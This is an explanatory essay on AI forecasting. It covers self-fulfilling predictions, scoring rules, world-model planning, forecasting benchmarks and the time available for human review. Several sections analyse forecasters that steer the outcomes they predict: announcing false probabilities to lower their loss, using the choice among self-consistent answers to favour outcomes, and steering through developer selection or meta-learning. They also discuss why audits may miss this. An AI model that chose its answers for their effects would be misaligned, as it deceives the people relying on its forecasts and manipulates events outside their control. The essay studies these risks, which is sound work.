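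Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out answers and repeats those that earned high rewards, also follows both parts if the reward depends on what happened after people acted on the answer. The same is true when developers estimate people's reaction and then search for the forecast with the lowest expected loss. But developers can also use such an estimate to keep a forecast honest. Fybish and Susnjak describe a "mitigation view" of performative prediction, in which developers model people's responses so that they can counteract them. Given the equation q = 0.2 + 0.4p, a program that solves for p = q will announce 1/3, while one that minimises expected loss will announce 0. Both use the same facts about the readers, but only the second chooses its answer for its effect.

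### Why proper scoring rules stop working

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that switching to another strictly proper scoring rule, one under which honesty is the only best answer when forecasts have no influence, does not by itself remove the problem. For any such rule and any forecast between 0 and 1, the world could react in a way that makes that forecast the only self-consistent one, yet gives another forecast a better expected score. This can happen even when the reaction is mild, so that each point of change in the forecast changes the outcome's probability by less than a point.

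A second theorem shows that such cases are the norm. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent. As the table shows, the learning part is zero at a self-consistent forecast, so such a forecast can score best only if the steering part is also zero. With squared error and two outcomes, that happens only if the influence is zero at that forecast or the forecast is exactly 50 per cent.

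For two outcomes and squared error, their limit on the error of the best-scoring forecast is half the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 0.4 allows an error of up to 20 points, which is the error in the newspaper example, and a sensitivity of 0.1 allows up to 5.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions, found the best-scoring forecast for each, and compared it with the probabilities that would result. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average distance between the two was 0.100. A forecast would be off by about that much if it put one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low. The median was lower, at 0.076, because the largest errors raised the average. The error was only loosely correlated with the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31). The simulated reactions are arbitrary and often strong,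 so these results show how much accuracy could be lost to steering, but they are a poor guide to the errors of forecasters in use.

For yes-or-no questions, the researchers found scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, given a limit on the sensitivity. Under these rules, the stakes must vary enormously with the probability. Their example is paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A model trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes were low. With three or more outcomes, this remedy fails because, for any given limit on the sensitivity, every proper rule leaves some minimum error that the designer cannot remove.

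Another approach is to ask for forecasts that depend on something observable, such as whether a queue forms outside the bank. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast exists again if the forecast affects the outcome only through that observation. But proper scoring rules still generally fail to give the forecaster an incentive to report it. In a variant of the bank example, suppose the bank fails half the time if a queue forms and 5 per cent of the time if none does, whatever the newspaper prints, and the chance of a queue equals the published chance of failure given a queue. Publishing the true figure of 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.149. Publishing the false figure of 0.3 lowers the expected loss to 0.120, because it makes a queue less likely and failure is harder to predict when there is a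 queue.

### Choosing among several correct answers

Even a forecaster that gives only self-consistent answers can have a choice to make. In Heitzig's start-up example, the AI system could announce 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 and be right. Because each of these forecasts is accurate once announced, its expected squared error is simply p(1 − p):

| Announced chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
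| 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |

The score is the same whether the firm probably fails or probably succeeds. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, also scores 0.1 and 0.9 equally. The founder's prospects therefore depend on whatever breaks the tie, perhaps the order in which the program tries candidate answers.

If the optimistic answer settled at 0.88 instead of 0.9, the system would no longer be indifferent. That answer's expected loss would be 0.106, so the system would score better by announcing 0.1 and scaring off the investors. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper rule and two outcomes, the best-scoring self-consistent forecast is always either the highest or the lowest available. A system that picked the best score would therefore never give a founder an honest forecast that fell between those two.

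Heitzig argues that any rule for picking one of several correct answers gives the system discretion, which a capable system could learn to use to bring about outcomes it favours. He would remove the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities instead of one. Repeated retraining also ends at one answer, but without comparing the answers' consequences. If the reaction rises smoothly with the forecast, a first forecast a little below 0.8 leads down to 0.1, and one a little above leads up to 0.9. The system then influences the firm's future through an accident of where it started, without steering towards either outcome.

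An example from Oesterheld and colleagues combines both problems. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p of a bank run, and the true probability is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and under squared error 0.1 and 0.9 tie at an expected loss of 0.09. But a forecast of 1 makes the true probability of a run 0.946, and its expected loss is only 0.054. The forecaster therefore scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which overstates the probability by about five points and nearly guarantees the run. Requiring forecasts to be accurate to within five or six points would not prevent the damage in this case.

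### Experiments on hidden incentives

These calculations identify which answers would score best, but a program may never find them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) separates three conditions. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the program's performance. It is *revealed* if the program would learn that behaviour, more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the program behaves that way. In the newspaper example, an incentive to announce 0 is present however the developers train the forecaster. Training by trial and error reveals the incentive, whereas retraining on past outcomes keeps it hidden. Even with trial and error, the forecaster might not pursue it after only a few hundred forecasts, because random variation would obscure the difference in scores.

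This makes the absence of steering hard to interpret. If a content recommender doesn't drive away its least predictable users, the reason may be that its training hides the incentive, or that working out which recommendations would drive them away is too difficult. The 2020 paper therefore uses "unit tests", environments so simple that a program should pursue any incentive its training reveals. One test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between a program's present and future rounds. The first of two actions earns slightly more now, and the second makes the next round more rewarding. A program rewarded only for the present round should always choose the first.

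Some programs learned to choose the second option when the experimenters added meta-learning, an outer training process that adjusts how the program learns. The inner process still rewarded only the present round, but the outer process compared results over longer periods and so favoured copies that had improved their own future conditions. In a simulated content recommender, strong meta-learning also raised performance partly by changing the users. These results show that a program can start to steer because developers change how they select it, even if they leave its stated objective alone. The environments were tiny and built to expose this behaviour, so it is unclear how common it is in commercial systems.

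Evidence from language models is less direct. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour, including their acquiescence, or tendency to agree with statements. The trained models predicted themselves far better than the original ones did, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Scoring a model's predictions against its earlier behaviour therefore overstated how accurately it predicted its current behaviour. Self-predictions came closer to the training target when the behaviour changed less.

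On DiscrimEval, a second set of questions in the same study, part of the apparent gain in self-knowledge arose because training made each model's behaviour more typical of language models in general. A predictor that used only the average behaviour of other models also became more accurate, so the researchers subtracted its improvement to measure self-knowledge. Steering would also have made the models easier to predict, but here the change appears to be a side effect of training. This is evidence that learning to forecast can alter the thing forecast, but it does not show a model choosing answers to make itself predictable.

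### A causal test for steering

An honest mistake and a useful lie can look the same in a forecaster's answers. The minimal definition of an agent given earlier is based on a formal test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The test checks whether a system would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. Experimenters change the probability to 0.1 and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. If it starts going left, it has adapted. They then repeat the experiment, but this time the mouse's choice doesn't affect anything that follows, including whether it gets the cheese. If the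 mouse no longer adapts, its earlier adaptation was for the sake of the cheese.

A simple version of this test is too broad for forecasters. If the newspaper's readers stopped reacting to its forecasts, the bank's true chance of failure would be 0.2, and an honest forecaster would also change its answer, from 1/3 to 0.2. To isolate steering, an experimenter can change the reaction in a way that leaves the honest answer where it was:

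| Reaction to the forecast p | True probability | Self-consistent forecast | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors panic | 0.2 + 0.4p | 0.33 | 0 |
| Nobody reacts | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The government rescues banks in trouble | 0.467 − 0.4p | 0.33 | 0.37 |

A forecaster whose answer moves from 0 to 0.33 to 0.37 across the three cases is responding to what its answers can achieve, while one that reports 0.33 in all three is not steering. An experimenter could make the same comparison with a language model in a simulated economy, first after training it on fixed records and then after rewarding it for the accuracy of answers that simulated people had acted on.

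The result also depends on where the experimenter draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues note that a program trained by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting once training ends, so their definition generally counts it as an agent only when its training process is included. If the newspaper's developers keep whichever version scores best, the published model may be a fixed table of numbers that passes every check for steering, because the steering occurs when the developers select the table. To detect it, an auditor would have to change how readers react, let the developers select again, and see whether they chose a different table.

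MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that whether the 2022 method finds an agent can depend on how someone draws the causal model. The method divides variables into ordinary ones, such as the mouse's position, and *mechanisms*, such as the slipperiness of the ice, which describe how ordinary variables affect each other. It does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues draw essentially the same mouse example with and without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the version that has them.

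The objection applies directly to forecasters. Suppose the newspaper's program receives its own circulation figures as an input and announces lower probabilities when more people will read them. The program may count as an agent if the researcher draws circulation as a mechanism, because it then adapts to a change in its influence. If she draws circulation as an ordinary input, the program only applies a fixed rule to its data. The program and its effect on the bank are the same either way. The objection doesn't undermine the comparison in the table, which covers only what the forecaster announces under each reaction, but it weakens any claim that the method alone can settle whether a forecaster is an agent.

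Their own measure replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score for how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a mouse that goes towards visible cheese 80 per cent of the time, the average log-probability given to the mouse's actual choice rises from −0.69 for a coin toss to −0.50 for the best goal-based model. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, and a mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69. A system scores zero for any outcome that it cannot affect, so a forecaster with no influence on the bank cannot count as pursuing the bank's failure or survival.

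This measure also depends on the researcher's choices. Almost any consistent system looks perfectly goal-directed if its goal can be to produce exactly the outputs it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring a language model by the text it writes. A researcher would have to measure effects on the banks instead, and could miss the steering entirely if she chose the wrong effect. She would also have to try different forecasting policies in the same setting, because records of one forecaster's statements and what followed are not enough. This is easy in a simulation, but few regulators would allow it with real depositors.

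### Whether training on past data prevents steering

The strongest reason to expect honest forecasts from a model trained on old records is that the outcomes have already happened. If developers train a model on banks that failed or survived in the 1990s, none of its answers during training can affect those banks. The part of the slope that comes from influencing outcomes is exactly zero, so a proper scoring rule rewards only accuracy. Much of language model training has this form, since the model learns to predict the next word of texts that people have already written.

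In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a paper on using powerful predictive models safely, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the related assumption that the model is *myopic*. A myopic model makes each answer the best prediction it can and does not choose early answers to make later ones easier. It would not, for example, try to turn the world into a supercomputer to predict it better, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. But they treat this as an assumption about what training produces, since a model that performs well on a prediction task could also be a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that seeks accuracy over the long run, or an agent with unrelated aims that predicts well for strategic reasons.

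Two imaginary models show why past data cannot reveal whether a forecaster would choose answers for their effects. The first gives the answer that will be accurate once people have read it. The second gives the answer with the lowest expected loss once people have read it. On banks from the 1990s, no answer can affect the outcome and the honest answer scores best, so the two models always agree and receive identical grades. If a newspaper then published their forecasts, the first would give 1/3 and the second 0. Training on fixed data neither rewards nor penalises the second model for steering.

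Which of the two models a developer gets depends on which kind training tends to find. Hubinger and colleagues think that prediction is a simple objective and therefore easier to instil than other goals. That is a reason for optimism, though "minimise the loss" is also a simple objective. If the first model takes its own influence into account, the second needs no more knowledge than the first, because both must know how readers react. A capable model could learn how readers react from its training data, which may include old opinion polls, central banks' forecasts and accounts of bank runs. It could then infer that it had an opportunity to steer events, even if it had never encountered that opportunity in training.

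Abram Demski's 2019 parable of the Predict-O-Matic dramatises this concern. Its characters argue over whether a machine built only to make accurate predictions will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. One suggested safeguard is to stop such a machine from recognising itself. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) discusses a machine whose model of the world may include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that the machine need not recognise as itself.

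Such a machine might still produce self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose its program forecasts by drafting a story about the coming year and revising the parts that seem implausible. The story includes a famous forecasting machine that has always been right, and a finance minister who acts on its advice. If the famous machine's forecast doesn't match the rest of the story, the program changes the forecast. That changes what the minister does, so the story needs another revision. The revisions stop at a self-consistent answer, where the forecast matches the events that follow from it. This can happen even if nothing in the program identifies the famous machine as the program itself or ranks the possible stories by their consequences. Without such a ranking, the program can influence events but does not steer them.

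The case for steering by inference is therefore weaker than the case for steering by selection. Steering by inference requires a model that treats a low loss as an aim even where training never tested that aim, and that understands its readers well enough to act on it. Steering by selection requires only that developers compare models by results that the models helped to produce, as in the 2020 experiments. It can also happen after training on fixed data. If a company trains ten models on old records, publishes forecasts from each for a year and keeps the one with the best record, its choice follows the steering part of the slope even though none of the training did. Consequence-invariant training would rule this out as well, because it never lets the effects of a model's published answers influence which model the company keeps.

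## Compute: from one forecast to a comparison of actions

The newspaper's forecaster could affect the bank only through the number it announced. A forecaster affects events more directly if someone uses it to predict the result of each available action and then takes the action with the best predicted result. In the heating system, the model of the house only predicts temperatures, and a short program uses those predictions to choose when to fire the boiler. Adding that program turns a forecaster into a planner without changing the model. The whole system now controls the temperature, even though the model's forecasts aren't skewed to influence it.

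A *world model* predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Researchers use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among its meanings. To plan with a world model, a system also needs a list of possible actions and a score that ranks their results. With a score that rewarded cold rooms, the householder's program would use the same model to keep the house cold.

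### Model predictive control

Chemical plants and oil refineries have long used planners of this kind, under the name *model predictive control*. The controller observes the present state, simulates candidate sequences of actions over a fixed number of steps, and scores each sequence. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then observes again and repeats the calculation.

Suppose that at four in the morning the rooms are at 17 °C. Each hour with the boiler on warms them by 2 degrees, and each hour with it off cools them by 1. Running the boiler costs £1 an hour before six o'clock and £3 afterwards. With two options in each of three hours, the controller has eight sequences to simulate:

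| 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | Temperature at 7 (°C) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 14 | £0 |
| on | off | off | 17 | £1 |
| off | on | off | 17 | £1 |
| off | off | on | 17 | £3 |
| **on** | **on** | **off** | **20** | **£2** |
| on | off | on | 20 | £4 |
| off | on | on | 20 | £4 |
| on | on | on | 23 | £5 |

The cheapest sequence that reaches 20 °C has the boiler on for two hours and then off. The controller switches it on and predicts 19 °C at five o'clock. But somebody left a window open for part of the hour, and the thermometer reads 18 °C. The controller simulates the four remaining sequences and finds that the house will be warm enough only if the boiler runs for both remaining hours. It keeps the boiler on, despite the higher rate after six, and the house reaches 22 °C. Under the original plan, the house would have been at 19 °C. A refinery controller has no fixed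 deadline like breakfast, so it usually adds a new step to the end of its plan each time it replans, so that it always looks the same distance ahead.

Because the controller corrects its plan after every step, it can work with a rough model. The model must still be right about the direction and approximate size of each action's effect, and the controller can't undo a step it has already taken.

### The price of looking ahead

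With K options at each of H steps, there are K^H possible sequences. The heating example has 2³, or 8. Planning a day by the hour would mean 2²⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million. A computer could still simulate them all, because each simulation is only a few additions. Forecasts about companies or governments take far more compute, because the system has to research each one.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, gives the price of one such forecast. A system made by the start-up FutureSearch estimated the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, which took five minutes and cost $8. It answered 7 per cent and cited 212 sources. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8 per cent, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

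At that price, comparing plans costs:

| Options per step | Steps | Sequences | Cost at $8 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | $160 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | $800 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | $8,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 | $8,000,000 |

A company with enough computers could finish all the forecasts in any row in five minutes by running them at once. Running them one after another would take an hour and forty minutes for the first row and about nine and a half years for the last.

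AI has changed the first row most. A forecast from a team of expert humans can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, so comparing 20 actions could cost $200,000. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that this is why decision-makers got little from forecasting in the past, since they need to explore many alternatives and a single probability doesn't tell them what to do. Some systems can also help write the list. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models formulate their own questions about the future before assigning probabilities.

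Looking further ahead remains expensive. With ten options per step, a tenfold fall in the price of a forecast lets a planner look only one step further on the same budget. The table's costs are for a planner that commits to a whole sequence in advance. Preparing a response to each of two possible outcomes at every step would create 20 branches per step and 64 million endings after six steps, at a cost of $512 million. Model predictive control avoids most of this cost by planning a single sequence and revising it as new information arrives. But it can undervalue actions that keep options open, because its simulations leave out that later information.

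### Searching without trying everything

A planner can cut the cost by *pruning*, which means abandoning unpromising plans early. Suppose it forecasts the ten possible first steps, keeps the best five, tries ten continuations of each, and again keeps the best five. Six steps then take 260 forecasts and cost $2,080 instead of $8 million. They take half an hour, because each round can start only after the previous one finishes. This method tends to discard plans that start badly but bring benefits later. Closing a bridge for repairs worsens traffic at first, so a planner that ranked partial plans by current traffic would discard the repair before forecasting how well the repaired bridge works.

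Another method is to forecast a random sample of complete plans. Forecasting a thousand of the million plans would cost $8,000, and the sample would almost certainly include at least one from the best 1 per cent. The chance of including one from the best 0.1 per cent is about 63 per cent, and the chance of finding the single best plan is one in a thousand. Sampling therefore works well when many plans are nearly as good as the best, but if only a few plans would avert a disaster, it will probably miss them.

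The planner could also screen all the plans with a cheap approximate model. If that model cost a hundredth of a cent per plan, screening a million plans would cost $100, and full forecasts for the best hundred would add $800. But choosing the plans with the highest scores also favours those that the model overestimates most. Suppose that every plan has the same 50 per cent chance of success and that the cheap model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest estimate among 20 plans will be about 9 points too high, and the highest among a million will be about 24 points too high. Full forecasts would expose many of these errors, but they can't recover good plans that were rejected in the screening. Full forecasts also contain errors, so using more compute to search more plans can make a planner more confident in its choice without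 improving the choice.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

Whether a planner can rely on AI forecasts depends on their accuracy, which most tests compare with that of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting politics, economics and world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41 per cent of the time.

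Some of that benchmark's questions are generated from data series such as share prices, where AI systems benefit from being able to look up and process figures. AI systems had matched superforecasters on those questions by May. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these, which no system had done before. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so its comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

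Hatch objects to this in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. He writes for Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. But he is right that the newer systems and the superforecasters had not answered any of the same questions. He wants a contest in which both have the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026.

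Competitions on the forecasting platform Metaculus come closer to what Hatch asks for, because people and machines answer the same questions. In the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. It was the first time one had won. The winner, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 building his system. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and luck strongly affects a single season's ranking.

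Metaculus also compares AI systems with its paid professionals, the Pros, whom Hatch does not count as superforecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so this result is not evidence of a real difference. The Pros' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

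### Whether more compute keeps improving forecasts

In an article that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that much of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit.

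The squared-error formula from the bank example shows how such a limit would work. If an event has a true probability of 30 per cent, a forecast of 40 per cent has an expected loss of 0.22 and a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.21, so perfect judgement would remove less than 5 per cent of the loss. But the 30 per cent may only reflect what present forecasters know. If a better-informed system could separate these events into half with a 10 per cent chance and half with a 50 per cent chance, its average loss would be 0.17. The dispute is about how many apparently random events a system could separate in this way.

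The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes Daniel Reeves's evidence for a limit on forecasting accuracy, which comes from a 2010 study of prediction markets that he co-wrote. The markets' errors were only about 3 per cent smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6 per cent smaller for film revenues. The blog's author replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets improved the squared-error score by 0.04 compared with guessing 50 per cent every time, whereas the Metaculus Pros improved it by 0.13 on their questions. The blog's author sees about a 70 per cent chance that AI will forecast much better than the best humans.

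He also estimates that if a market dominated by skilled humans gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that later happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54 to 62 per cent. He bases this range on analogies with earlier advances, including chess programs' lead over grandmasters, and admits that some of the figures are rough guesses.

The trend so far supports him but doesn't prove him right. Scores for general-purpose models on Metaculus have been rising by about 0.9 points a month. Software that guides a model through research and combines its forecasts raises scores by about as much as nine months of that progress, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Bots that drew on more research services also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42, though their developers may have been more careful in other ways too. Combining more forecasts does not keep improving the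 result. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12.08 points per question, a much worse result than that of a team of the best ten.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its Pros by mid-2027. Both sides would expect AI systems to have only just reached human accuracy at this stage, and the change between Wilson's last two seasons is too small to show whether progress has slowed. Forecasting does have some limits. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless about 15 days ahead because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow quickly.

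However, a limit on prediction doesn't limit planning to the same degree. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss with more than 50 per cent accuracy, but anyone can place the coin heads up. Similarly, a company that can't predict whether a supplier will fail can buy from two suppliers. Once forecasts are near their limit, extra compute may be more useful for comparing actions than for refining the forecast of a single event.

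### What follows an action and what the action causes

To compare actions, a planner needs to know what each one would cause. An accurate forecaster may instead predict outcomes under past practice, which is why the pneumonia algorithm rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

Suppose that a central bank has offered emergency loans mostly to weak banks, and that its records show the following:

| | Failed with a loan | Failed without a loan |
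|---|---|---|
| Weak banks | 240 of 800 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Strong banks | 3 of 100 (3%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| All banks | 243 of 900 (27%) | 145 of 1,100 (13%) |

A forecaster given only whether a bank received a loan will correctly predict failure rates of 27 per cent for banks with loans and 13 per cent for banks without. A planner that chose the action with the lower predicted rate would stop the loans. If the banks within each group were otherwise alike, 27.5 per cent of all banks would then fail, whereas lending to every bank would have cut the figure to 16.5 per cent. The forecasts were accurate for the old lending policy, which the planner replaced.

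The more actions a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one that looks good for the wrong reason. Firms pay large bonuses when business is good, so firms that pay them seldom go bankrupt the same year. A planner that searched company records for ways to prevent bankruptcy might recommend bonuses to a firm that was running out of money.

Forecasts have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the Democratic Party asking for its chance of winning a presidential election if it nominates Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The forecaster might give Newsom 50 per cent and Ocasio-Cortez 90 per cent, reasoning that the party would nominate a socialist only during an economic crisis that had already turned voters against the Republicans. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in every economic situation. The party wanted *causal* forecasts, which compare the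 candidates in the same situation, but it got *conditional* forecasts, which estimate each candidate's chance in the situations where the party would nominate them.

More compute can help here. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports a suggestion from researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute that a system could make a separate conditional forecast for every combination of the relevant background facts, then compare the actions within each combination. For the banks, this means comparing loans with no loans separately for weak and strong banks, which gives the right answer. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. That would be too much work for human forecasters, but a machine could do it for about $8,200 at the July price.

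The method fails if an important fact is missing. If the central bank made loans because of unrecorded private conversations, no number of forecasts based on the records would separate the effect of the loans from the reasons for granting them. The method also fails if the list includes something that the action changes. A loan may save a bank by calming its depositors, so comparing banks with equally calm depositors would hide the benefit. At least one company already does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

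FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* takes a narrower approach, limiting the causal claim to cases where a single decision-maker will soon make a choice she can't easily reverse, and the forecaster knows her full situation. Under those conditions, the forecaster would learn little new about the world from her choice, so the conditional forecast comes close to the causal one. The company says it has tested the method, but it also sells it.

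Causal forecasts are hard to test because we never observe what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. *Forecasting the way I think about it* objects that a person who holds everything else equal is hardly forecasting any more, since nobody can score the result. Randomised trials partly solve this by measuring an action's average effect across many cases. For single decisions, researchers can use simulated worlds. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game and predict what will happen next. The researchers can then run the same game with and without one change and score a causal forecast directly.

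A game is easier to forecast than the real world, so high scores in Freeciv would not prove much on their own. The difference between scores on conditional and ordinary questions may carry over better to the real world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's test, about a year before the November article, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Matching top superforecasters on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how good these systems would be as planners.

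### Whether a capable agent must contain a world model

A planner built around a forecaster contains a predictive model by design. Developers train many other AI agents by trial and error to respond to situations, without giving them such a component. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals requiring several steps must have learned a predictive model and cannot rely on habits alone. An observer can work out the probabilities that govern the environment from such an agent's choices.

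Their method is to offer the agent a series of either-or goals. The mouse on the icy floor slips a quarter of the time. An experimenter could ask a robot on the same floor to choose between two goals for its next 50 moves: slip at most k times, or slip more than k times. The robot's first action shows its choice. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so it prefers the second when k is small and the first when k is large. On this floor, its choice should change when k goes from 11 to 12. The experimenter can then estimate the chance of slipping as 12/50, or 24 per cent, without looking inside the robot.

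The theorem says how accurate such estimates must be. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and let δ be its failure rate, measured so that its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then

error in the estimate of P ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

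For P = 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent must handle 101 sub-goals to give the same accuracy. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to carry out long plans, even if it often fails. The bound is useless when n is 1, and a second theorem shows that this is unavoidable, because an agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action can be optimal even if nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

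Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The proof covers a finite environment whose rules never change and whose state the agent can fully see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. The extension still requires unchanging rules, which excludes settings such as markets, where people learn from the agent's behaviour and change their own.

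The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, but as Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan.

A system can contain an excellent world model without being an agent. The rules of chess specify exactly which position follows from any move, but a system that plays chess also needs the aim of winning, a way to search through possible moves, and a way to make them. Likewise, a forecaster's accuracy is no evidence that it pursues a goal. But a developer who wants to build a planner can skip much of the hardest work by starting with an accurate forecaster. After FutureSearch received a draft of Astral Codex Ten's July article explaining the difference between conditional and causal questions, the company added causal forecasts to its product.

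## Latency: when events outrun human review

A planner that takes five minutes per forecast is fast enough for a company choosing a supplier, but too slow for a train driver when an earthquake starts 91 kilometres away. The damaging waves travel at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach the train after about 26 seconds. Before then, a warning system has to detect the earthquake, estimate its size and send a message, and the train has to stop.

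### The time budget

A warning gives full protection only if all the steps, from the first sign of an event to the end of the protective action, together fit into the time available. The braking time in the table below is for a commuter train travelling at 50 miles an hour. It comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Earthquake Early Warning for an Infrastructure Network* (Minson, Cochran and colleagues, 2021), a study of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the railway around San Francisco. The other times are invented.

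| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Sensing: the first waves reach enough sensors | 4 |
| Computing: software estimates the coming shaking | 1 |
| Transmission: the message reaches the train | 2 |
| Human decision: the driver reads it and brakes | 5 |
| Physical action: the train comes to a stop | 17 |
| **Total** | **29** |

The total is 3 seconds too long. Without the driver's 5 seconds, it falls to 24, and the train stops with 2 seconds to spare. Sensing and computing happen before the forecast, so they determine the lead time, which is 21 seconds here. The message, the driver's response and the braking must all fit within that time.

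When there is time to act only if nobody reviews the forecast, the choice is between automatic action and no action. Braking is a partial exception, because slowing a train helps even if it doesn't stop in time. With the driver's 5 seconds included, the train would still be moving at about 8 miles an hour when the shaking arrived. Many other protective actions work only once they are complete. Minson and colleagues point out that equipment caught halfway to its safe position may be more vulnerable than equipment left in place.

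When a system acts automatically, people still make a decision, but they have to make it earlier. Railway managers can choose, months in advance, the level of forecast shaking at which trains will brake. This rule is a trigger, like the householder's temperature threshold, and it means the managers cannot judge each case as it happens.

### Why delay weakens control

An earthquake sets a deadline. Other processes have no single deadline but become harder to correct the longer they run. Suppose a rocket starts to tilt, and the tilt doubles every 2 seconds unless the engines correct it. During a delay, the tilt grows by a factor of

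2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

The tilt doubles every 2 seconds, so a tilt of 1 degree grows to 32 degrees during a 10-second review. If the engines can correct at most 10 degrees, the correction has to start within 6.6 seconds. A sensor that detected the tilt at half a degree would add only 2 seconds, the time of one doubling.

If the error doubled once a day, the same 10-second review would be harmless, because the error would grow by less than 0.01 per cent in that time. Whether a person has time to review a correction therefore depends on the ratio of the review delay to the error's doubling time.

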